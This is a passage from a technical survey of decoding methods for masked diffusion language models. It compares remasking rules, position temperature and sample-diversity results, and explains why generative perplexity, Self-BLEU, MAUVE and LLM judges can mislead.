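Hayakawa, Takida and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying MaskGIT Sampler and Beyond*, reached a similar conclusion by analyzing MaskGIT's sampler mathematically. The sampler is low-confidence remasking with added randomness. It draws a token for each masked position, adds Gumbel noise multiplied by $\alpha$ to the logarithm of each token's confidence, and keeps the positions with the highest totals. With $\alpha = 0$, this is plain low-confidence remasking, and with a very large $\alpha$ the order is random.

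The sampler draws token $x$ at a position with probability $p(x)$. The noise makes the chance of then keeping the token roughly proportional to $p(x)^{1/\alpha}$. The chance of both is proportional to

$$p(x) \times p(x)^{1/\alpha} = p(x)^{1+1/\alpha}$$

which is the ordinary temperature formula with a token temperature of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. An $\alpha$ of 1 acts like a temperature of 0.5, 3 acts like 0.75 and 12 like 0.92. Common implementations also reduce $\alpha$ during sampling, so the hidden temperature falls as the text fills up.

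The approximation is good when many masks remain and the sampler fills few of them per step. This helps to explain why MaskGIT often gets worse with more steps, which bring it closer to low-temperature sampling. For text, the formal guarantee is weak. With GPT-2's vocabulary, 1,024 masks, one token per step and $\alpha = 3$, the bound on the difference between the two distributions exceeds 1, the largest possible difference. In experiments on images, Hayakawa and colleagues nearly reproduced MaskGIT's results using only random positions and the hidden temperature. On text, using a masked model derived from MDLM, they found that the samplers with a hidden temperature had lower generative perplexity but far lower token entropy.

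Choosing the position before drawing the token, as random order and the lowest-entropy rule do, avoids this problem. Hayakawa and colleagues prove that a sampler of this kind reproduces the data distribution if it fills one position at a time and its predictions are exact, even when the choice of position depends on those predictions. With Zhang and colleagues' redraw, a confidence-based rule approximates this kind of sampler.

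Even without the hidden temperature, the order affects quality when the model fills in several tokens in one step. In the same tests on text, choosing evenly spread positions worked better with few steps, and choosing predictable positions worked better with many. A hybrid of the two gave a better trade-off between perplexity and entropy than using random order throughout, and with caching it generated text 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Spreading positions out helps because distant words are of little use to the denoiser in predicting one another but very useful in predicting the words between them.

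Samplers for large language models can control the same randomness with a position temperature. Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Temperatures*, sample the positions to fill with probabilities proportional to

$$c_k^{\,1/T_{\text{pos}}}$$

where $c_k$ is the confidence of the token drawn at position $k$. This is the same selection rule as MaskGIT's, with $T_{\text{pos}}$ in place of $\alpha$. By Hayakawa and colleagues' approximation, a position temperature of 1 therefore still sharpens the tokens about as much as halving the token temperature, as long as many masks remain. Raising it weakens the sharpening and makes the order more random.

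### Reopening words already written

In all the rules so far, a word stays once a step has ended with it in place. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, remove this limit with ReMDM, a sampler that can mask any visible token again. In a step from time $t$ to time $s$, it masks each visible token with probability $\sigma$ and fills each masked position with probability

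$$\frac{\alpha_s-(1-\sigma)\,\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}$$

which is just high enough to make up for the words it removes. Suppose 500 of 1,000 tokens are visible, the next step should have 510, and $\sigma$ is 2 per cent. The sampler removes 10 words on average and fills 20 of the 500 masks, instead of the 10 that ancestral sampling would fill. Because the share of masks follows the usual schedule, ReMDM can use a network from ordinary masked training.

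Wang and colleagues applied it to MDLM with 64-bit numbers and nucleus sampling. They generated 5,000 texts per setting.

| Source of text | Steps | MAUVE (higher is better) | Generative perplexity | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | | 1.00 | 14.8 | 5.44 |
| Autoregressive model | 1,024 | 0.760 | 12.1 | 5.22 |
| MDLM | 1,024 | 0.042 | 51.3 | 5.46 |
| MDLM | 4,096 | 0.035 | 50.9 | 5.45 |
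| ReMDM | 1,024 | 0.403 | 28.6 | 5.38 |
| ReMDM | 4,096 | 0.656 | 17.6 | 5.20 |

Extra steps helped MDLM only when the sampler could revise words. With revision, they brought MDLM close to the autoregressive model on MAUVE, though with four times as many network runs. The sampler kept about 90 per cent of the text visible for half of the steps and reopened 2 per cent of the visible words at each of those steps. At 4,096 steps, it reopened each word about 40 times on average. Token entropy fell from 5.38 to 5.20 nats as the steps increased, so part of the gain came with a loss of variety.

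Wang and colleagues found that they could push perplexity as low as they liked by tuning the remasking settings, but the text became less varied. In the extreme case, a text that just repeated the word "love" had a perplexity of 1.5. They therefore chose MAUVE as their main measure.

*NAVIRA* (Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly revision can destroy variety. It builds on PRISM, which adds a small trained component to a masked model to estimate how likely each visible token is to be correct. At each step, PRISM reopens the lowest-scoring tokens but chooses their replacements from the same network run, so the rejected tokens still influence the new ones. NAVIRA masks the rejected tokens first and runs the network again. Another version of NAVIRA randomly selects which tokens to reopen, favoring those with low scores, with a temperature that rises during sampling.

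The table shows generative perplexity, with token entropy in brackets, for a model with 170 million parameters. Qwen2.5-72B scored the text, so the perplexities aren't comparable with those computed using GPT-2.

| Network runs | No revision | PRISM | NAVIRA, lowest scores | NAVIRA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 76.3 (5.66) | 25.8 (5.17) | 12.2 (4.93) | 19.3 (5.20) |
| 256 | 72.2 (5.65) | 15.9 (5.17) | 6.4 (4.49) | 12.9 (4.96) |
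| 512 | 70.0 (5.62) | 11.2 (4.97) | 3.1 (3.74) | 6.2 (4.19) |
| 1,024 | 67.0 (5.62) | 7.6 (4.75) | 1.9 (2.91) | 2.7 (3.30) |

Always reopening the lowest-scoring words gives the lowest perplexity, but by 1,024 runs the entropy has collapsed to 2.91 nats, or about 18 equally common tokens per text. A low score can mean that a word is rare rather than wrong, so repeated revision tends to replace unusual but valid words with common ones. Reopening words at random keeps more variety at a higher perplexity, but it only delays the collapse. Its entropy at 1,024 runs is 3.30 nats, or about 27 equally common tokens.

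An AI judge still preferred a version that revises words at random, with a slightly different temperature schedule. At 1,024 runs, it gave that version 3.66 out of 10, against 2.77 for the version that always reopens the lowest-scoring words. Random revision improved the texts, but they were still poor.

Fomenko and colleagues also ran ReMDM and measured an entropy of 1.68 at 1,024 runs, far below the 5.38 that Wang and colleagues reported at 1,024 steps. The most likely explanation is that they used different remasking settings. These settings strongly affect the output, so neither figure describes ReMDM in general.

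Larger models benefit less from revision. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B with three revision methods that need no retraining, using two maths and two programming tests. In blocks of 32 tokens, the strongest method, WINO, improved the best accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points for LLaDA and 0.5 for Dream, which is small compared with the uncertainty. In blocks of 128, the gains were 1.3 and 1.5 points, but WINO still did worse than the plain threshold rule in blocks of 32.

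WINO estimates how probable each visible word would be if its position alone were masked, and masks the word again if the probability is too low. Calculating these probabilities exactly takes much more computation and did no better. The weak point was replacing the words, because LLaDA put the same word back in 75 to 90 per cent of cases and Dream in 80 to 95 per cent. Masking the neighbouring words as well didn't help.

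*Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) calls this tendency preservation bias and traces it to training, where the loss covers only masked positions, so the network isn't trained to correct visible words. Frković and colleagues also conclude that better revision probably needs retraining or a move to uniform diffusion. When tokens were drawn at random, WINO also narrowed the choice of words. On 500 maths problems, the average prediction entropy at the positions it reopened fell from 1.15 to 0.43 by the time it filled them again.

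## Diversity across repeated attempts at the same problem

People often run a language model many times on one problem. For example, a programmer can generate 64 versions of a function, test each one and keep one that passes. This only helps if the versions differ, because identical versions would all pass or all fail.

Reinforcement learning also depends on varied attempts. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train models to reason, the model attempts each problem several times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. If every attempt gets the same score, none is above average, so those attempts provide no training signal.

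The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Suppose a predictable sampler solves half of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest, while a varied sampler has an independent 50 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent, but the varied sampler has a pass@4 of about 94 per cent, while the predictable sampler stays at 50 per cent.

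Researchers estimate pass@k by generating $n$ attempts at a problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and working out how often a random selection of $k$ attempts would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 4 of 64 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 6 per cent and pass@16 is 69 per cent.

### One network, two orders

*The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of decoding the same three diffusion models, LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream. One used low-confidence remasking in blocks of 32 tokens, and the other always filled the leftmost mask. Both filled one token per step, for up to 256 tokens, at a token temperature of 0.6. The tests were GSM8K, HumanEval, MATH-500 (500 harder maths problems) and MBPP (short Python tasks).

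The table shows LLaDA's pass@1 and pass@128 in per cent. It includes a random order, which the team also tried.

| Test | Low-confidence remasking | Left to right | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 → 97.0 | 78.0 → 99.0 | 43.3 → 97.5 |
| MATH-500 | 30.4 → 71.4 | 27.9 → 75.6 | 14.1 → 70.6 |
| HumanEval | 40.5 → 67.1 | 34.5 → 83.0 | 12.4 → 64.9 |
| MBPP | 40.7 → 67.1 | 34.9 → 78.7 | 15.0 → 71.8 |

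Low-confidence remasking was ahead on all four tests with one attempt per problem, but left-to-right decoding overtook it with 128 attempts. The reversal was largest on the programming tests. Decoding in random order produced many broken texts because it often had to choose a word before any of its neighbours were in place.

Low-confidence remasking solved almost no problems that left-to-right decoding missed. With 1,024 attempts per problem, 21.3 per cent of HumanEval problems were solved only by left-to-right decoding, and 0.6 per cent (one problem) only by low-confidence remasking. Larger blocks, which give the sampler more freedom over the order, steadily lowered pass@k. The best token temperature was higher for low-confidence remasking than for left-to-right decoding, but remasking still fell behind when each order had its own best temperature.

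Papers on this subject usually call the left-to-right baseline "autoregressive", which is misleading because the network is still a diffusion model, with masks in every position to the right of the one it is filling. This is true of every left-to-right baseline in this section, so the experiments compare decoding orders. They don't show whether a model trained to write from left to right, such as Llama, produces more varied attempts than LLaDA.

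### Words where a solution can branch

Ni and colleagues trace the loss to forking tokens, which are words such as "Therefore", "Since" and "Thus" that steer the rest of the argument. Several continuations are usually plausible at such a word, so the denoiser's prediction there has high entropy.

A left-to-right sampler draws the word at a fork, where the text could continue in different ways, before any later text exists. Low-confidence remasking fills easier positions first, often including text after the fork, and that text has settled the choice by the time the sampler draws the word. On MATH-500, the entropy of these words when drawn was much lower with low-confidence remasking than with left-to-right sampling, although the average entropy over all tokens was about the same. Ni and colleagues call this entropy degradation.

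Olausson and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a Python program that can do a statistical calculation with either of two libraries, numpy or statistics. The import line at the top names the library the program uses. The two can give different answers. For the list 1, 2, 3, numpy's default standard deviation is about 0.82, whereas the usual function in statistics gives 1.

Suppose the denoiser gives numpy and statistics equal probability on the import line, but gives numpy 90 per cent in the function body. Whichever line is filled in first determines the library, because the other has to match. If the checker accepts only the answer from statistics, about half of attempts can succeed when the import line is filled in first, but only about 10 per cent when the body is.

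| How the sampler fills the two gaps | Attempts that use statistics | At least one in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Import line first | 50% | 99.9% |
| Function body first, as the more confident position | 10% | 65% |
| Low-confidence remasking | 5% | 40% |

Low-confidence remasking does worst because it draws a word for both gaps and keeps the one with the higher confidence. If it draws "statistics" for the function body, the confidence is only 0.1, so it discards that word and keeps the import line's word, which is numpy half the time.

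Filling the function body first and low-confidence remasking do badly for different reasons. Filling the body first is harmful only because the denoiser gives numpy different probabilities in the two gaps. A perfect denoiser would give it the same probability in both, since the words always match, so the order would not matter. Low-confidence remasking would favour the likelier library even with a perfect denoiser. If both gaps were 70 per cent numpy and 30 per cent statistics, it would choose statistics only when both draws were statistics, which happens 9 per cent of the time.

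Olausson and colleagues checked whether real forks behave like this. They took the 1 per cent of positions with the highest entropy in texts that LLaDA generated from left to right, and forced each position to take each of its five most likely values. The share of these positions that led to at least two different well-formed outcomes ranged from 44 per cent on GSM8K to 79 per cent on MATH-500. As low-confidence remasking filled in other words, the entropy at a fork fell at a roughly constant rate per word.

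### Position temperature

Their remedy is the position temperature $T_{\text{pos}}$ from the previous section. The sampler chooses the next position at random, with probabilities proportional to $c_k^{\,1/T_{\text{pos}}}$, where $c_k$ is the confidence of the token drawn at position $k$. When $T_{\text{pos}}$ is near zero, this is ordinary low-confidence remasking, and when it is very high, the order is close to uniformly random. If the sampler is choosing between a position with confidence 0.9 and a fork with confidence 0.5, it picks the confident position 99.7 per cent of the time at $T_{\text{pos}} = 0.1$, 76 per cent at 0.5 and 64 per cent at 1.

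Raising the token temperature doesn't achieve the same thing. According to *FEROM* (2026), the token temperature in LLaDA's released code changes which tokens the sampler draws, but confidence is still the probability before the temperature is applied. Olausson and colleagues also prove that including the temperature in the confidence wouldn't help in a typical case. Suppose the best token's logit is 3 higher than its only rival's at a confident position and 1 higher at a fork. The confidences at the two positions are 95 and 73 per cent at temperature 1, and 73 and 58 per cent at temperature 3. Both fall, but the confident position stays ahead at every temperature.

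That proof scores each position by its most likely token, whereas LLaDA's code scores the token drawn, so different draws can still lead to different orders. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (Jeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the order varied between attempts at the same GSM8K problem, on a scale where 0 means identical orders. The average rose from 0.32 at a token temperature of 0.6 to 0.45 at 1.2. Token temperature therefore does affect the order in practice, but only by changing which tokens are drawn.

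Olausson and colleagues tested position temperature by generating 64 attempts per problem, with position temperature fixed at 1 and token temperature at 0.8. The table gives pass@1 and pass@64 as percentages.

| Model and test | Left to right | Low-confidence remasking | With position temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, GSM8K | 75.9 → 99.0 | 78.8 → 98.0 | 72.7 → 99.0 |
| LLaDA-8B, MATH-500 | 29.6 → 77.0 | 34.1 → 73.4 | 28.4 → 75.2 |
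| LLaDA-8B, HumanEval | 26.8 → 76.8 | 41.8 → 70.7 | 25.9 → 76.2 |
| LLaDA-8B, MBPP | 30.3 → 76.8 | 39.1 → 67.4 | 28.7 → 76.6 |
| Dream-7B, GSM8K | 64.6 → 99.7 | 80.6 → 97.7 | 66.7 → 99.3 |
| Dream-7B, MATH-500 | 34.3 → 81.4 | 42.3 → 81.8 | 29.4 → 82.2 |
| Dream-7B, HumanEval | 43.6 → 92.7 | 57.0 → 87.2 | 32.8 → 87.2 |
| Dream-7B, MBPP | 46.8 → 87.6 | 54.9 → 80.4 | 40.6 → 87.8 |

With 64 attempts per problem, position temperature recovered most of what low-confidence remasking had lost on LLaDA, and matched left-to-right decoding on Dream except on HumanEval. The choice of problems creates an uncertainty of about 3 to 7 points on MATH-500 and the programming tests, so the differences on MBPP are the clearest.

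Position temperature adds variety but lowers accuracy on single attempts. On HumanEval, LLaDA's pass@1 fell from 41.8 per cent with low-confidence remasking to 25.9 per cent with position temperature, about the same as with left-to-right decoding. Low-confidence remasking outperformed both alternatives for up to eight attempts on HumanEval and up to four on MBPP, so it is the better choice when only a few attempts are planned.

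Position temperature failed most clearly with Dream on HumanEval, where it lowered pass@1 by 24 points and gave no gain at 64 attempts. It also fell short on MBPP for LLaDA-2-mini and SDAR, which their developers had converted from autoregressive models with relatively little diffusion training. That training used under 200 billion tokens for LLaDA-2-mini and about 50 billion for SDAR, compared with 2.3 trillion for LLaDA. Olausson and colleagues suggest that position temperature pushes the sampler towards random order, which only a well-trained diffusion model handles well. The models also differ in size, from 1.7 to 16 billion parameters, so the amount of training may not fully explain the results.

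The best setting also varies. On HumanEval, LLaDA did best with position temperatures of 0.5 to 1, while 0.1 was too close to the ordinary rule and 2 too close to random order. Olausson and colleagues give no method for choosing the temperature in advance.

### Counting network runs instead of attempts

Pass@k treats all attempts as equal, but some cost much more than others. The confidence threshold rule often fills several positions in one run of the network. To randomise it, Olausson and colleagues fill a position with probability

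$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_k-\lambda)/T_{\text{pos}}}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the threshold. With their settings of 0.6 for the threshold and 0.1 for the position temperature, a position with confidence 0.9 has a 95 per cent chance in each step and one with confidence 0.5 has a 27 per cent chance. The ordinary rule would always fill the confident position and keep postponing the other until its confidence rose, unless no position passed the threshold.

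On LLaDA, this randomised threshold needed 43 to 62 network runs per attempt, compared with 139 to 243 for left-to-right decoding. It performed slightly worse than left-to-right decoding for the same number of attempts, but better for the same number of runs. The next table compares each method's result closest to 4,000 runs per problem, with the number of attempts in brackets.

| Test | Left to right | Ordinary threshold | Randomised threshold |
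|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.8 (16) | 97.7 (96) | 98.3 (96) |
| MATH-500 | 64.0 (16) | 70.6 (64) | 73.5 (64) |
| HumanEval | 64.6 (16) | 64.2 (64) | 69.2 (64) |
| MBPP | 71.6 (32) | 66.8 (96) | 75.4 (96) |

Most of the gain on MATH-500 comes from making more attempts with the same compute, which the ordinary threshold also allows. On the programming tests, the gain also required randomising the order. Randomising didn't help Dream on MATH-500, where it scored 80.4 per cent at 64 attempts, against 80.7 per cent with the ordinary threshold.

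The saving doesn't carry over to a comparison with real autoregressive models, because each of their network runs takes less computation.

A high pass@k is also useful only if the correct attempt can be identified. Tests do this for code, but maths answers usually have no such check. When Olausson and colleagues took the most common answer among LLaDA's attempts, accuracy with the randomised threshold levelled off sooner and lower than with left-to-right decoding, because the wrong answers were more varied and the correct ones less dominant. When a separate reward model chose the answer, the randomised threshold again beat left-to-right decoding for the same compute, although the ordinary threshold did about as well as the randomised one.

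### Delayed words or discarded draws

Jeon and colleagues dispute that delaying the forking words causes the loss of diversity. They attribute the loss to the draws that low-confidence remasking discards, which is also the previous section's explanation for that method's lower entropy within a text.

Their clearest example has ten possible solutions, each 128 tokens long, with no two sharing a token at any position. One solution has a probability of 20 per cent and the other nine share the remaining 80. The first token the sampler keeps determines which solution it writes. If the sampler chooses the position before drawing the token, it writes one of the nine less likely solutions 80 per cent of the time, as it should. Low-confidence remasking instead draws a token at all 128 positions and keeps the one with the highest probability, so it writes one of those nine only if no draw comes from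 the likeliest solution. The chance of that is $0.8^{128}$, or about 1 in 2.5 trillion.

LLaDA shows a similar pattern on GSM8K. At a token temperature of 1.2, only about 1 per cent of the tokens that low-confidence remasking kept were not the most likely token at their position. Jeon and colleagues found that the figure was 36 to 38 per cent with a rule that first picks the position whose most likely token has the highest probability, then samples a token there. Attempts under low-confidence remasking still differed from one another, but mainly because the order in which positions were filled varied.

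The position-first rule also postpones uncertain words, so it should do badly if delay is the main problem. But its pass@k was about the same as left-to-right decoding's on all four tests, for both LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5. This is strong evidence that the main problem is discarding draws.

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares low-confidence remasking on LLaDA with the lowest-entropy rule, which also chooses the position first. With 16 attempts per problem, the lowest-entropy rule solved 60.6 per cent of MATH-500 and 67.0 per cent of HumanEval, while low-confidence remasking solved 46.5 and 57.3 per cent.

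Delay may still explain a smaller part of the loss. In Ni and colleagues' tests, the lowest-entropy rule came closer to left-to-right decoding than low-confidence remasking did, but still fell short of it. The success of position temperature fits both explanations, since it causes forks to be decided earlier and also gives unlikely draws a better chance of being kept.

### Other ways to spread attempts apart

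Jeon and colleagues change only how the first token is sampled. Their sampler starts at the position where the denoiser is least certain, draws a token there at a temperature of 0.9, and then follows the position-first rule at 0.6. On the HumanEval problems that LLaDA gets wrong with greedy decoding, the sampler solved 69.7 per cent with 64 attempts, compared with 54.5 per cent for left-to-right decoding. On GSM8K, the corresponding figures were 94.0 and 93.0 per cent. Raising the temperature of the first token in left-to-right decoding had little effect, so the choice of position seems to matter.

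The sampler that Fang and colleagues propose aims at whole-text temperature, which sharpens the probabilities of complete texts. For each token it might place, it runs the network once more to see how the remaining gaps would look. With inverse temperature $\lambda$, it scores the candidate by

$$\hat\Delta = \sum_{j}\ln\sum_{u} p_j(u)^{\lambda}$$

where $j$ runs over the remaining gaps and $p_j(u)$ is the new prediction for token $u$ there. The sampler draws an initial token and several alternatives at the ordinary token temperature. It considers the alternatives in turn, and always switches to one with a higher score. It switches to one with a lower score only with probability $e^{\hat\Delta_{\text{new}}-\hat\Delta_{\text{old}}}$.

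In the A and B example from the temperature section, A has ten equally likely endings and B has one. With $\lambda = 2$, the score is $\ln(10 \times 0.1^2) = \ln 0.1$ for A and zero for B. The sampler always accepts a switch from A to B, but accepts a switch from B to A only 10 per cent of the time. After enough proposed alternatives, B appears in 82 per cent of texts, the same share as under whole-text sharpening.

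The table shows pass@1 and pass@16 for LLaDA at an ordinary token temperature of 0.5.

| Sampler | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence remasking | 34.9 → 46.5 | 41.0 → 57.3 | 48.4 → 64.5 |
| Lowest prediction entropy | 29.4 → 60.6 | 38.7 → 67.0 | 44.4 → 75.1 |
| Random order | 25.1 → 63.0 | 19.6 → 54.9 | 27.9 → 68.5 |
| Look-ahead sampler | 36.0 → 70.0 | 38.5 → 69.5 | 46.9 → 77.8 |

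The look-ahead sampler had the best pass@16 on every test and nearly matched low-confidence remasking on a single attempt. Its gain over the lowest-entropy rule was large on MATH-500 but only 2 to 3 points on the programming tests. It also uses several extra network runs for every token. These can run in parallel without adding steps, but they add computation, and the comparison counts only attempts. Fang and colleagues didn't include left-to-right decoding. On WeDLM, a block diffusion model that uses the lowest-entropy rule by default, their sampler and the default both scored 87.5 per cent on MATH-500 with 32 attempts.

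A sampler can also vary the prompt. TAPS, the method in *Denoising Time Matters* (2026), adds random noise to the prompt's vectors in the early denoising steps, then fades it out, because early noise changes what a text is about while late noise mostly changes its wording. TAPS also rescales the noisy vectors and mixes them with the originals, since unrestricted noise made the texts worse.

The gains in solved problems are small. TAPS raised pass@5, the share of problems solved in at least one of five attempts, from 90.6 to 91.2 per cent on GSM8K, from 39.2 to 42.2 on MATH-500, and from 52.4 to 56.7 on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests. Simply excluding tokens far less likely than the top one also reached 42.0 on MATH-500. TAPS had a clearer effect on the variety of correct answers. The share of correct HumanEval+ programs with identical structure fell from 58 to 46 per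 cent.

TAPS is also one of the few such methods with results on creative writing. LLaDA wrote 16 stories for each of 250 prompts, and TAPS raised the average difference in meaning between stories from 34.8 to 41.0 on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o's quality ratings hardly changed, with coherence going from 6.05 to 5.98 out of 10.

Other methods coordinate the attempts directly. Olausson and colleagues mention one by Lamont and colleagues (2026) that generates several texts together and pushes their internal representations apart to discourage duplicates. They consider this method, TAPS and position temperature complementary because each changes a different part of the sampler.

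### Training on varied attempts

Ni and colleagues used their finding to simplify reinforcement learning for diffusion models. They trained LLaDA with ordinary GRPO on attempts written from left to right, which makes the exact probability of each attempt easy to compute. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.6 to 89.1 per cent, compared with 82.2 per cent after the same training with a fixed random order. The trained model could still fill several tokens per step, so left-to-right decoding was necessary only during training.

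Left-to-right attempts are slow to generate, however, and Olausson and colleagues found no clear advantage for them when training time was fixed. In 72 hours on four graphics processors, GRPO completed about 44,000 training steps on GSM8K with the randomised threshold and about 21,000 with left-to-right decoding. In the final tests, the model trained with the randomised threshold did as well as the left-to-right one or better. But the ordinary threshold often did as well too, so the higher pass@k didn't reliably lead to better training. Olausson and colleagues trained with an approximate probability for each text, while Ni and colleagues used an exact one, and this difference may affect the result.

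Jeon and colleagues compared attempts from their entropy-first sampler with left-to-right attempts in three training methods on all four tests, with equal computation per run. The entropy-first attempts gave higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. Each accuracy is the best of ten checkpoints, selected by their scores on the test itself, which inflates both samplers' results and makes the smallest differences hard to trust.

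## How quality and diversity are measured, and where the measures fail

A computer can check a maths answer or test a program, so pass@k requires no judgement of how well a text reads. Stories and news reports have no such test, so researchers have to estimate how good the generated texts are and how much they differ, and every common estimate can be badly wrong.

Franca and Tong showed this by building four text generators that involve no neural network, only counts from ordinary web text:

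- The repeated list writes the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, then starts again, until it has 1,024 tokens.
- The copied half draws 512 tokens at random from the 5,000 most common ones, then writes the same 512 again.
- The phrase bank strings together five-token phrases drawn at random from the 5,000 most common.
- The random words come independently from the 64 most common tokens.

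The table compares them with human text and two continuous diffusion models, Plaid and CoBit-M. Self-BLEU measures how much a generator's texts overlap with one another, so a lower score means more varied text. MAUVE measures how close generated text is to human text, with a score of 1 for a perfect match.

| Source | Generative perplexity | Token entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
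| Human web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| Repeated list | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Copied half | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 |
| Random words | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 |

All four untrained generators write gibberish, but the repeated list has a lower perplexity than Plaid and a higher token entropy than human text.

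### Generative perplexity

The logarithm of generative perplexity splits into two parts:

$$\ln \text{Gen-PPL} = \frac{1}{L}\Big[H(G) + \mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,R)\Big]$$

Here $G$ is the distribution of generated texts, $R$ is the scoring model's distribution, and $L$ is the length of a text. $H(G)$ is the entropy of whole texts, which is high if the generator could write many different ones. The other term measures how far the generator's distribution is from the scoring model's.

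Perplexity on human text depends partly on the entropy of that text, which is the same for every model, so a lower score always means a better fit. Generative perplexity depends partly on the entropy of the tested model's own output, so a lower score can mean better text or less variety, and the score alone doesn't show which. A generator that always writes the text to which the scorer assigns the highest probability gets the lowest possible score, lower even than a perfect copy of the scorer would get.

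The distance term doesn't measure lost variety either. It rises when the generator writes texts to which the scorer assigns low probability, but not when the generator leaves out whole kinds of text.

The repeated list scores well because about 61 per cent of its tokens come after the first pass through the list, when GPT-2 Large can predict them from the earlier pass. Some shorter lists scored even better. Those with a token entropy in the same range as trained models had perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14, far below the 17.1 of human text.

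### Token entropy and repetition

Token entropy measures variety within a single text. The repeated list is the same text on every attempt, so it has no variety across texts, but it has the highest token entropy in the table because it contains 400 different tokens.

Trained models can fail in a milder way. CoBit-M's perplexity and token entropy are both close to those of human text, but its Self-BLEU is about eleven times as high. Self-BLEU measures how many runs of two to four tokens each text shares with others from the same generator, with identical texts scoring 1.

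Self-BLEU misses repetition inside a text. Texts with a copied half score 0.053, almost the same as human writing, because each text repeats only itself. Dividing the number of different runs of $n$ tokens in a text by the total number of runs would catch this repetition. In a text with a copied half, about 512 of the 1,020 five-token runs are different, or 50 per cent, whereas in ordinary prose nearly all of them are. But a text of randomly chosen rare words would also score well on this distinct n-gram measure, and a set of such texts would have a low Self-BLEU, so both measures need a separate check that the texts make sense.

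Franca and Tong propose another check, position-wise entropy, which computes the entropy of the tokens at each position across a generator's texts and averages the results. The repeated list scores zero. But this check also fails to detect the copied half, which has the same position-wise entropy as 1,024 independent draws even though copying halves the true entropy of its texts.

The entropy of whole texts would measure diversity directly, but estimating it takes far too many samples. In a set of 1,024 texts, almost every text is unique, so the simplest estimate is about $\ln 1{,}024$, or 6.93 nats, whether the model can write a few thousand texts or billions.

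### Closeness to human text

MAUVE uses a network, here GPT-2 Large, to turn each text into a vector, sorts the vectors into clusters, and compares how the generated and human texts are distributed across them. A model that writes only sports reports would fill few clusters and score badly, even if the reports were good. All four untrained generators scored badly on MAUVE, at 0.010 or less.

MAUVE scores depend heavily on the set-up. Every trained model in Franca and Tong's tests scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, and the gap between the best and worst shrank from 0.62 to 0.36. Duo, a uniform diffusion model, dropped from fourth place to eighth as the number of texts grew. Scores can differ even more between papers. MDLM at 1,024 steps scored 0.042 in Wang and colleagues' tests of remasking and 0.827 in Franca and Tong's tests. The two groups used different numbers of texts and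 different samplers, so MAUVE scores are useful mainly for comparing models within the same table.

The choice of network affects how generators rank more than the choice of distance formula does. Franca and Tong computed MAUVE and three other distances with each of five networks. When they kept the network fixed, the four distances gave almost the same ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.97 (1 means the same order). Changing the network moved one model, ELF-M, from second place to ninth.

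Embedding-based diversity measures call for caution for the same reason. The semantic diversity score in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of twenty models, for example, depends on a single network. It also doesn't test whether the texts are any good, so incoherent texts can score as diverse.

Franca and Tong also built a measure that needs no neural network. They fit one text compressor to human writing and another to generated writing, then count the extra bits each needs to store the other's texts. If the compressor fitted to generated text stores human writing badly, the model is missing some of what people write. If the compressor fitted to human text stores generated writing badly, the model writes things people don't. For ELF-M, the first test gave 0.181 extra bits per byte and the second only 0.050, so its texts resembled human ones but covered less of the range of human writing. The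 compressors use at most the previous two and a half characters of plain English text as context, so the measure tests spelling and word fragments, not whether an argument holds together.

Such distances can also show that text is getting worse while its perplexity improves. As CoBit-M and a smaller relative of ELF-M took more sampling steps, the perplexity of their texts fell below that of human text, but on another of the distances the texts moved steadily further from human text. CoBit-M's texts became more alike, while the other model repeated more words within each text.

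### Judges, artificial and human

Franca and Tong had four language models compare pairs of full-length texts. For each pair, a model could pick the better-written text, or call both good or both bad. The researchers converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess.

The judges differed most in how often they expressed no preference. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra did so in 22 per cent of comparisons and MiniMax-M3 in 93 per cent. MiniMax-M3's ratings were therefore close together, and it ranked the random words third out of 21 sources. The other three judges rated all four untrained generators below every trained model.

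A judge that sees only two texts at a time cannot detect that a model keeps writing the same text. Nemotron, as judge, ranked CoBit-M third among the twelve trained models despite its high Self-BLEU, and Nemotron's ratings generally rose as diversity fell.

Nine people compared the first 35 words of texts from the twelve trained models and from real web pages. They rated ELF-M and Plaid above the real text. Each source appeared in only 41 to 49 comparisons, so these differences may be due to chance, and 35 words are too few to show whether a text stays on topic.

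Nemotron's ranking of the trained models had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking. Franca and Tong take this as support for measuring quality with a suitable language model instead of generative perplexity. But in their published figures, generative perplexity had a correlation of 0.66 with the same human ranking. Nemotron's clear advantage is that it rejects word lists. This small study doesn't show that it does better than perplexity on ordinary trained models.

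### Why one temperature per model misleads

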